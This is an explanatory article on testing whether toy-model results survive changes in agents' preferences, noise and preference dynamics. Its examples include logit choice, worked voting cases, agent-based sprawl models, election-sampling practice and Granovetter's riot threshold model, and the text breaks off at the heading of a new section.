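# Testing Toy-Model Results Across Different Preferences, and What Passing the Test Shows

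## Toy models, preferences and what it means for a result to generalize

A toy model is a deliberately simple model, built to show how one mechanism works rather than to match a real case in detail. In economics, voting theory and research on machines that learn from human feedback, the mechanism usually runs through agents who want something, so the modeller has to specify what they want. For convenience, modellers usually assume that everyone wants the same thing, goes on wanting it, and never picks the wrong option by accident. The modeller then derives a result from these assumptions, which is a specific claim such as "the population splits into two groups". Real people differ, change their minds and make mistakes. Checking whether the result still follows when the agents do too is one kind of robustness analysis, the practice of changing a model's assumptions to see whether its result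 still follows.

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) characterizes a toy model as one that is strongly idealized, represents only a few causal factors, and refers to some phenomenon outside itself. The model's target is that phenomenon, or the real system or population in which it occurs. Standard examples include Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of residential segregation and the equations ecologists use for predators and prey. The category has no sharp boundary, since models vary in how simple and how idealized they are.

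Some toy models are built within a well-confirmed theory. An astronomer who computes the Earth's orbit from the Sun and the Earth alone leaves out every other planet, but can use Newtonian mechanics to work out how much the omission matters. Reutlinger and colleagues call such models embedded and the rest autonomous. Schelling's model is autonomous, and so are most models built around preferences, because they are not based on a confirmed general theory of what people want. A modeller therefore cannot calculate how much a false assumption distorts the result. In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) presents robustness analysis as the substitute, in which the modeller replaces the assumption and checks whether the result changes.

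### Why the agents are so alike

Modelers assume identical agents largely because it makes the mathematics easier. Cherrier's *The Price of Virtue* traces how economists came to prize "tractability", roughly how easily a model can be manipulated and solved. For its sake they assume, among other things, quadratic functions and a single representative agent who stands in for the whole population. Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent, two leading macroeconomists, conceded in 1979 that most applied work used linear models because of the computers of the day, not for any theoretical reason. Such assumptions can persist after the original reason for them is gone. The representative agent made a generation of macroeconomic models solvable, but it also kept their users from asking how a shock changes the distribution of income. Cherrier calls this a tractability trap.

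In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) describes and criticizes another reason economists had for modeling many consumers as one. They wanted model economies with one stable equilibrium, because otherwise it is hard to say what a change of policy would do. Theorems from the 1970s showed that the textbook assumptions about individual consumers do not guarantee this when an economy has many consumers. An economy with a single textbook consumer does have a unique and stable equilibrium, so macroeconomists used one consumer to represent them all. Kirman judges that the conditions under which a varied group of consumers behaves like one person are too special for most economists to find plausible.

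*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) also offers a principled defence of treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. It argues that an explanation ending in "tastes differ" ends the inquiry, whereas an economist who rules that answer out has to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes. For example, someone may listen to more good music the more of it they hear. Stigler and Becker explain this without a change in taste by supposing that listening builds skill, so that an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to, which lowers the effective price of appreciation. Their argument supports a research strategy but isn't evidence that people are alike, and they say themselves that their thesis can't be proved directly and has to be judged by its results.

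Toy models leave out agents' errors for a simpler reason. If agents sometimes choose badly, a surprising outcome might come from the mechanism or from their mistakes, and the modeller would have to separate the two. Reutlinger and colleagues cite perfect rationality as a typical deliberate distortion, like an infinitely large population.

### The parts of a model

For the purpose of testing preferences, it helps to split a model into four parts:

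- the core assumptions, which stay the same in every variant that the modeller tests (who acts, what they choose between, how choices combine into an outcome);
- the preference distribution, a description of which preferences occur in the population and how common each one is;
- the noise, meaning random departures of choices or reports from what a person's preferences recommend;
- the preference dynamics, the rule by which preferences change over time.

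The result follows from all four together. In the convenient case, the distribution puts all its weight on a single preference, the noise is zero and the dynamics change nothing. These three settings are then auxiliary assumptions, simplifications that the modeller could have made differently. Heterogeneity, or differences in preferences between members of the population, enters through the distribution. Adding it usually requires other choices, because once people differ, the modeller also has to decide who meets whom and how much each person's wishes count, questions that don't arise when everyone is the same.

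Noise needs a formula, and the most common one is the logit choice rule. Suppose a person faces several options and option *i* has utility *uᵢ* for them. The probability that they choose it is

P(*i*) = exp(*βuᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*βuⱼ*)

where the sum runs over all the options on offer and *β*, which is zero or more, sets how closely choices track utility. With two options one unit of utility apart, the better one wins 73% of the time at *β* = 1 and 95% of the time at *β* = 3. The lecture slides in the Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit* give the two extremes. As *β* falls to zero every option becomes equally likely, and as *β* grows without limit the person always takes the best one, so the error-free agent is a limiting case of the noisy one. The slides also note that choice data cannot pin down this parameter by itself. Double every utility and halve *β*, and all the probabilities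 stay as they were, which means that strong preferences with a lot of noise and weak preferences with little noise can look the same from outside.

Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, derives the rule from axioms by the psychologist Duncan Luce, one of which requires that the odds of choosing *x* over *y* stay the same whatever other options are available. A modeller who adds logit noise therefore adds a particular kind of error, one that satisfies this condition.

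### Varying a parameter, a structure or a framework

*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes a procedure that starts with one model, varies it in some respect and checks whether a chosen implication still holds. The variants in which it holds make up the robustness set. A result is fragile if it no longer holds after a small or plausible change. *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman, 2008) introduced the distinction between the three main ways to generate variants, using models of predators and prey.

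In the simplest predator-prey model, prey multiply at a rate *r*, predators die at a rate *m*, and *b* measures how efficiently predators turn captured prey into offspring. The ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is *rb/m*. A pesticide that harms both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the ratio falls, leaving more prey per predator. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle.

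Parameter robustness analysis means trying other values of *r*, *b* and *m*. The principle passes this test, since a pesticide lowers the ratio whatever positive values one starts from. Structural robustness analysis changes what the model contains. Weisberg considers an environment that can support only so many prey. With a ceiling *K* and a capture rate *c*, the ratio becomes *rb/m* − *r/(cK)*, and a pesticide still lowers it as long as the predators can survive at all. The same change removes the original model's endless regular oscillations, so a variant can preserve one result while removing another. Representational robustness analysis replaces the modelling framework. Weisberg and Reisman swapped the equations for simulations of individual animals and found that the principle held there too.

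Failures at this last level can be more informative than successes. Houkes and colleagues describe a result about communities of scientists that held in several kinds of simulation but not in a later one that represented research as an exchange of arguments. Its builders could then identify which of its assumptions made the difference, and so say more exactly what sort of inquiry the earlier result applied to.

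Changes to preferences can be of any of these types. Moving people's ideals further apart, or raising the share who hold a minority view, changes a parameter. Letting preferences respond to what neighbours do changes the structure, and so does a new rule for how much people mind a bad outcome. Replacing one representative agent in an equation with a thousand separate agents in a simulation changes the framework. The type of change depends partly on how the modeller wrote the model. For example, adding noise to error-free agents looks like a structural change, but a modeller who began with the logit rule and a very large *β* can add it by lowering *β*, which is a parameter change.

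Testing for one type of robustness does not cover the others, because each type of test keeps something fixed. A modeller who varies the parameter values keeps the structure, and one who varies the structure normally keeps the mathematical framework. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni define robustness analysis with respect to "particular modelling assumptions". On that definition, a claim that a result is robust is incomplete without a statement of what it is robust to.

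### Two senses of "generalize"

Saying that a result generalizes may mean that it holds in more models or that it holds in the target, the real system being modelled. Robustness analysis directly supports only the first claim. In Weisberg's account, it yields a conditional statement that, other things being equal, a certain property will appear if a certain structure is present. The modeller looks for a property shared by a varied group of models, finds the common structure that produces it, interprets the mathematics empirically, and checks for conditions under which the structure no longer produces the property. Explaining or predicting a real case also requires knowing that the structure is present there and that no other cause overrides it.

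According to Houkes and colleagues, we can learn about a real city or electorate from a result that holds throughout the robustness set only if we have reason to think that the set includes a correct model of that city or electorate. Adding models to the set does not provide that reason. Someone can widen the range of preferences tenfold and still leave out the population they care about, for instance because its members influence one another and the agents in the models do not. The biologist Richard Levins, who started the modern discussion in the 1960s, hoped to learn more from agreement among false models, and philosophers still disagree about how much of that hope is justified.

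### Five people and one setting

A small case shows how differently two results from the same model can behave. An assistant must pick one volume setting for five people who share a room. Each person has an ideal setting, and each suffers a loss equal to the squared distance between the chosen setting and the ideal. Nobody errs and nobody's ideal moves. Consider two claims about the mean of the five ideals:

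1. The mean minimizes total loss.
2. No other setting beats the mean by majority vote.

Let the ideals be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3, where the total loss is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, and any other setting gives a higher total. The mean also wins a majority vote against any other setting, because the people at 1, 2 and 3 prefer it to anything higher and the people at 3, 4 and 5 prefer it to anything lower.

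Now let the ideals be 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The mean is 4, where the total loss is 3 × 16 + 2 × 36 = 120, compared with 200 at setting 0. The first claim still holds, but the second fails because the three people at 0, a majority, prefer setting 0 to setting 4.

It takes much less than this to break the second claim. Move one person in the original group from 5 to 6, and the mean rises to 3.2 while the people at 1, 2 and 3 all vote for 3 instead. With five voters the claim holds only when the mean coincides with the median, the middle ideal, and most lists of five numbers do not oblige. The first claim, by contrast, needs no luck. Write *x* for the setting, *aᵢ* for the ideals and *μ* for their mean. Then

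Σ(*x* − *aᵢ*)² = 5(*x* − *μ*)² + Σ(*aᵢ* − *μ*)²

The last term does not depend on *x*, and the term before it reaches its minimum, zero, when *x* equals *μ*. This proves the result for every list of ideals, which is more than any number of simulations could cover.

When votes are noisy, the majority's preferred setting can lose. Suppose the group with ideals 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 votes between settings 0 and 4, and each person follows the logit rule with utility equal to minus the squared loss and *β* = 0.05. The people at 0 have 16 units at stake and vote for their preferred setting 69% of the time. The people at 10 have 64 units at stake (a loss of 100 against one of 36) and do so 96% of the time. Setting 4 wins about 64% of these votes. The majority still prefers setting 0, but its members vote against their own preference more often than the minority's do because they have less at stake.

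The first claim, that the mean minimizes total loss for every distribution of ideals, depends on squared loss, which has been part of the core throughout. Suppose instead that each person's loss is the plain distance from their ideal. For the ideals 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, the total loss is 3 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 24 at the mean but only 20 at setting 0. The claim is now false, because the median minimizes total loss and the mean may not. A modeller who checked only the ideals 1 to 5 would have missed this, since there the mean and the median are both 3.

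The error-free vote has the same result as before, because it depends only on which setting is closer to each person, and squaring the distances does not alter that. Under the logit rule, however, plain distance gives everyone 4 units at stake, so the minority loses its advantage and setting 0 is the more likely winner at every *β* above zero.

The first claim held for every distribution of ideals, but a preference also includes how fast a person's loss grows with distance from their ideal. As Houkes and Vaesen write in *Robust!*, "Robustness analysis cannot confirm its own constraints." The constraint here was squared loss, which modellers adopt out of habit. Cherrier explains that it is popular because a decision-maker who faces it needs to know only the expected value of an uncertain quantity, not the rest of its distribution. The same mathematical fact is why the first claim seemed not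 to depend on the distribution.

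## How to choose and vary the preferences in a model

Hand-picked lists of ideals, like those in the volume example, can be enough to disprove a claim, but they are a poor way to find out how widely it holds. A systematic test has five steps. The modeller states the result precisely enough that a test could show it to be false, chooses which features of the preference distribution to vary, sets a range for each feature, runs or solves the model for each variant, and maps where the result holds.

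### Stating a result that can fail

The claim that people's preferences affect urban sprawl is true in almost any model of a town, so we learn little by testing it. A claim can fail if it specifies a sign (more varied preferences increase sprawl), an ordering (households with mixed priorities end up better off than those with one overriding concern) or a size (varied preferences add at least 10% to the number of outlying houses). Claims about size fail most easily, since an effect can shrink from 10% to 2% without changing sign.

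A claim can also be too strict to pass any test. In *Models we Can Trust*, Istrate (2021) gives the example of agents who choose between two states, A and B, and all prefer A. They act in random order and each moves to A on its turn, so eventually every agent is in A. If agents instead pick B with a small probability *ε* on each turn, the population no longer settles with everyone in A, however small *ε* is. Istrate replaces the claim with a weaker one, that in the long run each agent is in A with probability 1 − *ε*, which becomes the original claim when *ε* is zero. With 100 agents and an error rate of 1%, an average of 99 are in A, but all 100 are there only 37% of the time. A modeller who would be content with 99 should say so before running the model, because anyone who defines failure after seeing the output can choose a definition that lets the result pass.

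### Which features to vary

In a model where five people have ideal volumes of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the simplest feature to change is the mean. Raising every ideal by 2 moves the mean from 5 to 7. The earlier claim that no other setting beats the mean by majority vote still holds, because the distances between the ideals haven't changed.

A mean-preserving spread moves people's ideals further apart without changing their mean. The ideals 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 also have a mean of 5, but their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 8 instead of 2. The claim holds for these ideals too. If the mean had also changed, the modeller could not have told which change caused a different outcome.

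A distribution is skewed when one tail is longer than the other. The ideals 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 have the same mean and variance as 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, but the claim fails for them because their mean is 5 and their median is 4.

A population may also consist of distinct types. Suppose half the people want a volume of about 2.2 and the other half about 7.8. The mean is still 5 and the variance still 8. In the group with ideals 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, three of the five people are within 2 units of the mean, but in the divided population nobody is. Any result that depends on having someone in the middle may therefore fail in the divided population, even if it holds under every change of spread.

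Finally, preferences can be correlated with position or power. In the example with ideals 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, suppose one person has three votes and everyone else has one. If the person with three votes is at 5, the mean, 5, still wins. If that person is at 9, setting 7 beats setting 5 by four votes to three. The two cases have the same ideals and the same numbers of votes, and differ only in which ideal is paired with three votes. In other models, the position might be a place in a social network, a sum of money or a turn in the order of arrival.

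### One model of sprawl, five populations

Brown and Robinson (2006), in *Effects of heterogeneity in residential preferences on an agent-based model*, compared several of these features in a model of how a town spreads. Robinson, in *SLUCE's Original Model for Experimentation (SOME)*, describes the model's simplest version. A town starts as a single service centre on a grid of cells that differ in scenic quality. Ten households arrive at each step. Each one looks at a limited sample of cells, 15 by default, and settles on the cell with the highest utility:

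utility = (1/*d*)^*a* × *q*^*b*

Here *d* is the distance to the nearest service centre, *q* is the scenic quality of the cell, and *a* and *b* are the weights the household puts on each. After every hundred households arrive, a new service centre opens near the last of them. The measure of sprawl is the number of developments outside a fixed circle around the original centre. In this simple version, all households have the same weights.

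Brown and Robinson added a third consideration, similarity to one's neighbours, and took the weights from a survey of residents in southeastern Michigan. An earlier analysis of that survey had found seven groups of people with similar preferences. They then filled the model in five ways:

- with preferences drawn at random;
- with the survey average for every household;
- with draws from a single distribution that had the survey's mean and standard deviation;
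- with seven groups, where every household had its group's average;
- with seven groups, where households varied around their group's average.

This design lets the modeller separate the effects of different features of the preferences. Replacing the survey average with draws from a single distribution adds spread without changing the mean. The single distribution and the seven internally varied groups should have about the same overall mean and spread if each group is weighted by its size. Any difference in results between those two populations would therefore come from the shape of the distribution or from how the preferences vary together.

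Brown and Robinson found that heterogeneous preferences significantly changed both sprawl and the clustering of development. The University of Waterloo's account of the project, *Spatial Land Use Change and Ecological Effects (SLUCE)*, reports that variable preferences increased sprawl and that "generalist" households reached the highest average utility. The model's rules may explain the increase in sprawl. A household that cares mostly about scenery may settle far out, which happens less often when all households have the same average preferences. If such a household is the hundredth to arrive, the next service centre opens near it, and the surrounding land then attracts households that want to live close to services.

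Fifteen years later, Zhang and Robinson (2021) rebuilt the model in *Replication of an agent-based model using the Replication Standard*. They corrected some problems in the original and found that the improved version supported its results qualitatively. The two models had "relational equivalence", which means that they show the same relationships between inputs and outputs but need not produce the same numbers. The replication therefore supports the sign of the effect more than its size. A differently built model, in *Introducing preference heterogenity into a monocentric urban model* by Filatova, Parker and van der Veen, also supports this direction. Its agents traded land in pairs, and differences in how much people value proximity were enough on their own to make the city expand.

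### Where the ranges come from

Brown and Robinson had a survey of the region they were studying. Modellers without one often choose values by hand. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a simulation study of the market for personal data, calls this "calibration by convenience" and warns that it gives researchers too much freedom over the outcome. The paper also rejects brute-force sweeps through all possible values as a remedy. A sweep shows where a result fails, but it gives implausible combinations of values as much weight as plausible ones.

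Good measurements exist for some preferences. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preferences Survey, which measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and the tendency to return favours and to punish unfair treatment among 80,000 people in 76 countries. To measure patience, interviewers offered a hypothetical choice between money today and a larger sum in a year, then adjusted the larger sum after each answer to estimate the amount at which the respondent would be indifferent. The patience score combines this estimate with the respondent's own rating of their willingness to wait. Falk and colleagues chose the questions and their weights by checking how well the answers predicted choices in experiments with real money.

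Only about 10% of the variation in preferences in the survey is between countries, so a model with one representative person per country leaves out most of the variation. Country averages are also correlated, at 0.71 for altruism and willingness to return favours, and at 0.23 for patience and risk taking. If similar correlations hold among individuals, a modeller who draws each trait independently gets the right averages and spreads but the wrong combinations of traits within individuals.

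Preferences also vary with a person's position, such as their sex or age, and some of these patterns differ between countries. Women are on average less willing to take risks than men, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and this difference has the same direction in nearly all of the countries. Patience peaks in middle age in the OECD countries, which are mostly rich, but declines steadily with age in the others. A modeller who wants to link patience to age therefore needs to try a range of possible relationships.

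Even with data this good, the modeller must decide how to turn survey scores into model parameters. Falk and colleagues report standardized scores, with a world mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a patience score of 1 is not a discount rate that can go into an equation. Some of the measured spread is also error. They report that when people answer a single question of this kind twice, the two answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. If the correlation is 0.5 and the rest is error, the standard deviation of true preferences is about 0.7 of the measured one, so a sensible range for the spread would be roughly 0.7 to 1 times the measured value. The choice of question also matters. Across countries, the patience measure correlates at only 0.09 with the World Values Survey item on thrift, which seems to measure much the same thing. Researchers have begun to use the scores to set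 up simulated people. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) does this with language-model agents, but leaves unresolved whether they agree with human respondents.

In *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) reviewed the proceedings of three series of AI conferences up to 2023 and found 163 papers with experiments on elections. In 130 of them, voters ranked the candidates. Of these 130, 62.3% used only synthetic data, and 16.2% (21 papers) used only impartial culture, the assumption that each voter's ranking is drawn uniformly at random from all possible rankings. More than half of the papers used impartial culture at least once, although Boehmer and colleagues call it highly unrealistic. It is an easy choice because it has no parameters to set and is the same distribution in every paper. Boehmer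 and colleagues accept it as a yardstick for comparing papers but urge researchers to add other sources of preferences.

The choice of sources to add depends on the purpose. A researcher who knows what the real data look like can choose a method that generates similar elections. One who wants to cover as many kinds of election as possible should include highly structured ones, which may be unrealistic but can expose behaviour that would not appear with other data. For generally realistic data, Boehmer and colleagues recommend combining real elections with three synthetic methods. Euclidean models place voters and candidates at points in a space, and each voter ranks nearer candidates higher. They recommend preferably using more than two dimensions. In urn models, a ranking becomes more likely each time a voter casts it, and they recommend keeping this contagion low. The Mallows model starts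 from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it.

Evenly spaced parameter values can also produce uneven steps in disagreement, as the Mallows model shows. In this model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to *φ*^*k*, where *k* is the number of pairs of candidates that it puts in the opposite order from the central ranking. At *φ* = 0 everyone votes the same way, and at *φ* = 1 the model becomes impartial culture. The value of *φ* halfway between these extremes of disagreement depends on the number of candidates. At *φ* = 0.5, voters disagree with the central ranking on average on 60% as many pairs as random voters would if there are 3 candidates, 32% if there are 10, and 4% if there are 100. Adding candidates while holding *φ* at 0.5 therefore also raises the level of agreement. Boehmer and colleagues recommend a rescaled parameter, norm-*φ*,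 which equals this percentage, so that equal steps in the parameter are equal steps in disagreement.

### Changing several features together

A modeller who changes one feature at a time, restoring each before changing the next, can call a result robust even though two changes together would overturn it. Suppose seven people with ideal volumes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 vote between settings 4 and 8, each choosing the closer one. Setting 4 wins by five votes to two. If the person at 9 gets three votes, setting 4 still wins, by five to four. If instead the person at 5 moves to 7, it wins by four to three. With both changes, it loses by four to five.

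As features are added, changing one at a time covers a rapidly shrinking share of the possible combinations. With five features at three levels each, it covers the starting point and two alternatives per feature, or 11 of 243 combinations.

Research on land use suggests that such interactions are common. *Effects of agent heterogeneity in the presence of a land-market* reports experiments that varied both budgets and location preferences under several versions of a land market. Differences in budget mostly affected social and economic outcomes, and differences in preference mostly affected the spatial pattern, but these relationships became more complex as the model included more market mechanisms. Huang (2013), in *Exurban land cover and land market evolution*, adds that when agents differ, a model needs a market mechanism such as competitive bidding to reproduce the results of classical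 city models. A researcher who varied the agents without including bidding might conclude that the classical results fail when agents differ, even though the missing market was part of the cause.

*The problem with zoning* (2010) describes a model that varies four things together: how much people like low density, how much this preference differs between people, how strictly the authorities enforce zoning, and how much each development harms its neighbours. Sprawl did not always occur even when most residents preferred low density, and the effects of zoning depended on the distribution of preferences, which a test at a single level of enforcement could not have shown.

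Comparing a model with simpler versions of it serves a similar purpose. *Emergence from Emergence* (2025) describes a simulated financial market whose traders both learn and differ in their preferences. It compares how realistic this market is with two simpler models, one that includes only the differences and one that includes only the learning. If neither is as realistic as the full model, the modeller knows that adding just one of the two would have been misleading.

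### Running the model and mapping the results

If a model can be solved with algebra, the modeller may be able to work out exactly where the result holds. Otherwise the modeller has to run it, and a model with random elements needs many runs per variant, because two runs with identical preferences will differ by chance. Zhang and Robinson had trouble with this when they compared their version of the sprawl model with the original. The difficulties they name include capturing how much the output varied and needing the original authors to publish all of their output.

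With one or two features, an ordinary chart can map the results by marking each combination as a pass or a failure. The points should be closer together near the boundary between passes and failures, because some results fail abruptly. Istrate compares these cases to phase transitions in physics, where moving a parameter slightly past a critical value changes the behaviour of the whole system. A coarse grid may show that a result holds at one value and fails at the next without showing whether it weakened gradually or failed abruptly.

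Whole distributions are harder to arrange on a chart, but Szufa (2024), in *Map of Elections*, developed a way to do it for rankings. One generates many elections by different methods, calculates the distance between each pair, ignoring the names of voters and candidates, and plots them so that similar elections appear close together. Fixed landmarks, such as an election in which all voters agree and one in which votes are as diverse as possible, make the map readable. Szufa then colours the points by outcome. One map shows how long a computer takes to find the winners under a particular voting rule, with the slowest cases near impartial culture and the fastest near full agreement. A modeller could colour the same map by whether a result holds. The map would also show when twenty distributions that seem different are all close together, which a list of passes would not.

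### What a run of passes shows

Suppose a modeller draws *n* distributions independently, under a fixed random rule, and the result holds in every one. Let *p* be the failing share, meaning the probability that a distribution drawn under this rule makes the result fail. The chance that all *n* draws pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

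For 20 passes the bound is about 14%, for 100 passes about 3% and for 1,000 passes about 0.3%. So 20 passes in a row are compatible with a result that fails in one distribution out of eight.

The bound holds only for the sampling rule used. Suppose an election has 100 candidates and rankings drawn from the Mallows model, and a result fails whenever voters disagree with the central ranking on more than 80% as many pairs of candidates as random voters would. A modeller who draws norm-*φ* evenly between 0 and 1 gets a failing value 20% of the time, and has about a 1% chance of seeing 20 passes in a row. A modeller who draws *φ* itself evenly between 0 and 1 gets a failing value less than 2% of the time, and has about a 70% chance of seeing 20 passes in a row. Both are testing the same result in the same model, and both could truthfully report that they sampled the whole range from full agreement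 to randomness.

The formula also does not apply to variants chosen on purpose. Brown and Robinson's five populations are informative because of how they differ, and treating them as five random draws would give a useless bound of 45%.

### Searching for a distribution that breaks the result

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare failures. If a result fails in one distribution out of a thousand, 100 random draws will miss every failure about 90% of the time. The alternative is to look for failures deliberately, as Istrate describes for the order in which agents act. The modeller starts with a result that holds when the order is random and tries to construct an order that breaks it. The modeller then works out what the damaging orders have in common and restates the result for the widest class of orders in which it holds. In the example where all agents prefer A, an order that never gives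 one agent a turn can leave that agent in B forever. The result therefore needs the condition that every agent eventually gets a turn. The random order already met this condition, so the original result didn't have to state it.

Istrate proposes similar attacks on other parts of a model, including its social network and its starting conditions. A search over preferences works best when the modeller tracks the size of the result as well as whether it passes. Among the seven people choosing between settings 4 and 8, giving the person at 9 extra votes and moving the person at 5 each cut the winning margin from three votes to one. A record of passes alone would miss both effects, but a modeller tracking the margin would try the two changes together and find the failure on the next attempt.

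The two methods show different things. A counterexample proves that the result does not hold for every distribution, but it does not show how common failures are, and the distribution that breaks the result may not resemble any real population. A search that finds no counterexample does not provide an estimate of how often the result fails, because the searcher did not draw distributions at known rates. Such a search is stronger evidence if it is good at finding failures, which the modeller can check by running it on a similar result already known to be fragile.

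## Why the average preference does not settle the outcome

A modeller who knows where to look can more quickly find a distribution of preferences under which a result fails. Where to look depends largely on how people's behaviour responds to their own preferences and to what everyone else does. In the simplest case, the spread of preferences does not affect the outcome, which depends only on the mean.

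### Straight and curved responses

Suppose five people each have a score from 0 to 10 for how much they like parks, and each gives a park $2 per point. They give $50 in total whether their scores are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 or 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. In general, if a person with score *θ* gives *a* + *cθ*, then *N* people give *N*(*a* + *cm*) in total, where *m* is the mean score. Variance and skew don't appear in this formula, so changing them doesn't affect the total if the mean stays the same.

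The average preference settles the outcome only if everyone's response follows the same straight line. If one person gives $1 per point and another gives $3, the total depends on who has which score. With scores of 2 and 8, they give $26 in total, but if they swap scores, they give $14.

Now suppose that everyone gives the square of their score in dollars. The average gift is then *m*² plus the variance of the scores, which comes to $27 for the first group of five and $33 for the second. A modeller who replaced either group with five people of average taste would predict $25. For other smooth curves *f* and a modest spread, the average response is roughly

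*f*(*m*) + ½ *f*″(*m*) × variance

where *f*″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the curve bends. Spread raises the total if the curve bends upwards and lowers it if the curve bends downwards.

In a yes-or-no decision, a small change in preference can flip the choice at a threshold and has no effect elsewhere. Suppose each of 100 people buys a ticket if it is worth at least its price to them. At a price of $10, nobody buys if the ticket is worth $8 to everyone. If it is worth $4 to half of them and $12 to the other half, the mean is still $8, but 50 people buy. At a price of $6, all 100 people buy if they all value the ticket at $8, but only 50 buy if their values are split. Varied tastes can therefore raise sales when the mean value is below the price and lower them when it is above.

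### A riot that one person can stop

Unlike the ticket buyers, who ignore one another, the people in Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) watch what others do before making a yes-or-no decision. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter adapted the idea from Schelling's work on housing, where the thresholds are for leaving a neighbourhood, and his main example is a riot. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so cautious people wait until it is large. An instigator has a threshold of 0 and will start alone.

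In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before a person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

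Every step in that example relies on a single person, which may look contrived, so Granovetter also tried normally distributed thresholds. Let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose threshold is *r* or less. If *r* people are rioting now, *F*(*r*) will be rioting in the next period, so the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*, which is where the curve of *F* meets the diagonal on a graph. According to *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019), such a point is stable when the curve crosses the diagonal from above. The curve's slope is then less than 1, meaning that each extra rioter brings in fewer than one more.

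With 100 people, a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of *σ*, the equation is

*r* = 100 Φ((*r* − 25)/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. People with thresholds below 0 act as instigators, and those with thresholds above 100 never join. Starting from an empty street, the solutions are:

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Rioters at the end |
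|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 |
| 12.2 | 5 to 6 |
| 12.3 | nearly 100 |
| 30 | 99 |
| 50 | 90 |
| 100 | 66 |

The jump comes when the curve just touches the diagonal, with a slope of 1. Solving for that point gives a standard deviation of 12.22 and 6.2 rioters, which agrees with Granovetter's figures of about 12.2 and six. As the standard deviation increases further, the number of rioters falls towards 50, because a very wide spread leaves almost half the crowd with thresholds above 100.

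At a standard deviation of 12, four people have thresholds of 4 or less, and the riot stops there. If it reached nine people, it would spread to nearly everyone. The slope of the curve at the stopping point helps show how close a crowd is to that kind of spread. The slope is about 0.2 at a standard deviation of 10 and about 0.7 at 12. If one person with a threshold of 25 becomes an instigator, the riot at a standard deviation of 10 ends with two people instead of one, while the riot at 12 ends with nearly 100 instead of four. A modeller who treated the slope of 0.7 as fixed would expect only three or four extra rioters, but the slope increases as the riot grows.

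Many low thresholds do not guarantee a large riot. If a crowd contains one instigator and 30 people with a threshold of 5, only the instigator riots. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) finds more generally that the low thresholds must also be spaced so that participation can pass every intermediate stage.

The shape of the distribution also determines whether participation jumps. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) analyses a population in which a fixed share of people act from the start and the rest have thresholds expressed as shares of the population. When the thresholds follow a symmetric hump centred on 50% (a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2), final participation jumps from a quarter of the population to all of it as the share of starters reaches one ninth. If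 the thresholds are instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their mean is still 50%, but any share of starters above zero eventually brings in everyone in a very large population. With 5% starters, final participation is about 6% with the hump-shaped distribution and 100% with the even one.

In other cases participation rises without a jump. If the number of people with each threshold is proportional to that threshold, and *s* is the share of starters, the final share of participants is *s*/(1 − *s*) until *s* reaches one half. It is 67% with 40% starters, 82% with 45% and 100% with 50%. A result such as "a few more starters make little difference" therefore holds for any share of starters under one distribution of thresholds, but fails at one particular share under another.

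Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. Such a crowd has no instigator 37% of the time, and another 14% of the time it has one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of these crowds produce no rioters or just one, though they all come from the same population. In his simulations where people gave extra weight to what their friends did, the crowd that had produced 100 rioters usually produced only one, and the crowd that had produced one rarely produced more than five to ten. The small riot is therefore much more robust than the large one, even though the two original crowds differ by one person.

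Random behaviour can make such outcomes more predictable. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of it makes cascades less sensitive to the exact thresholds. This is plausible because someone who joins by accident can fill a gap between other people's thresholds.

### When others follow and when they compensate

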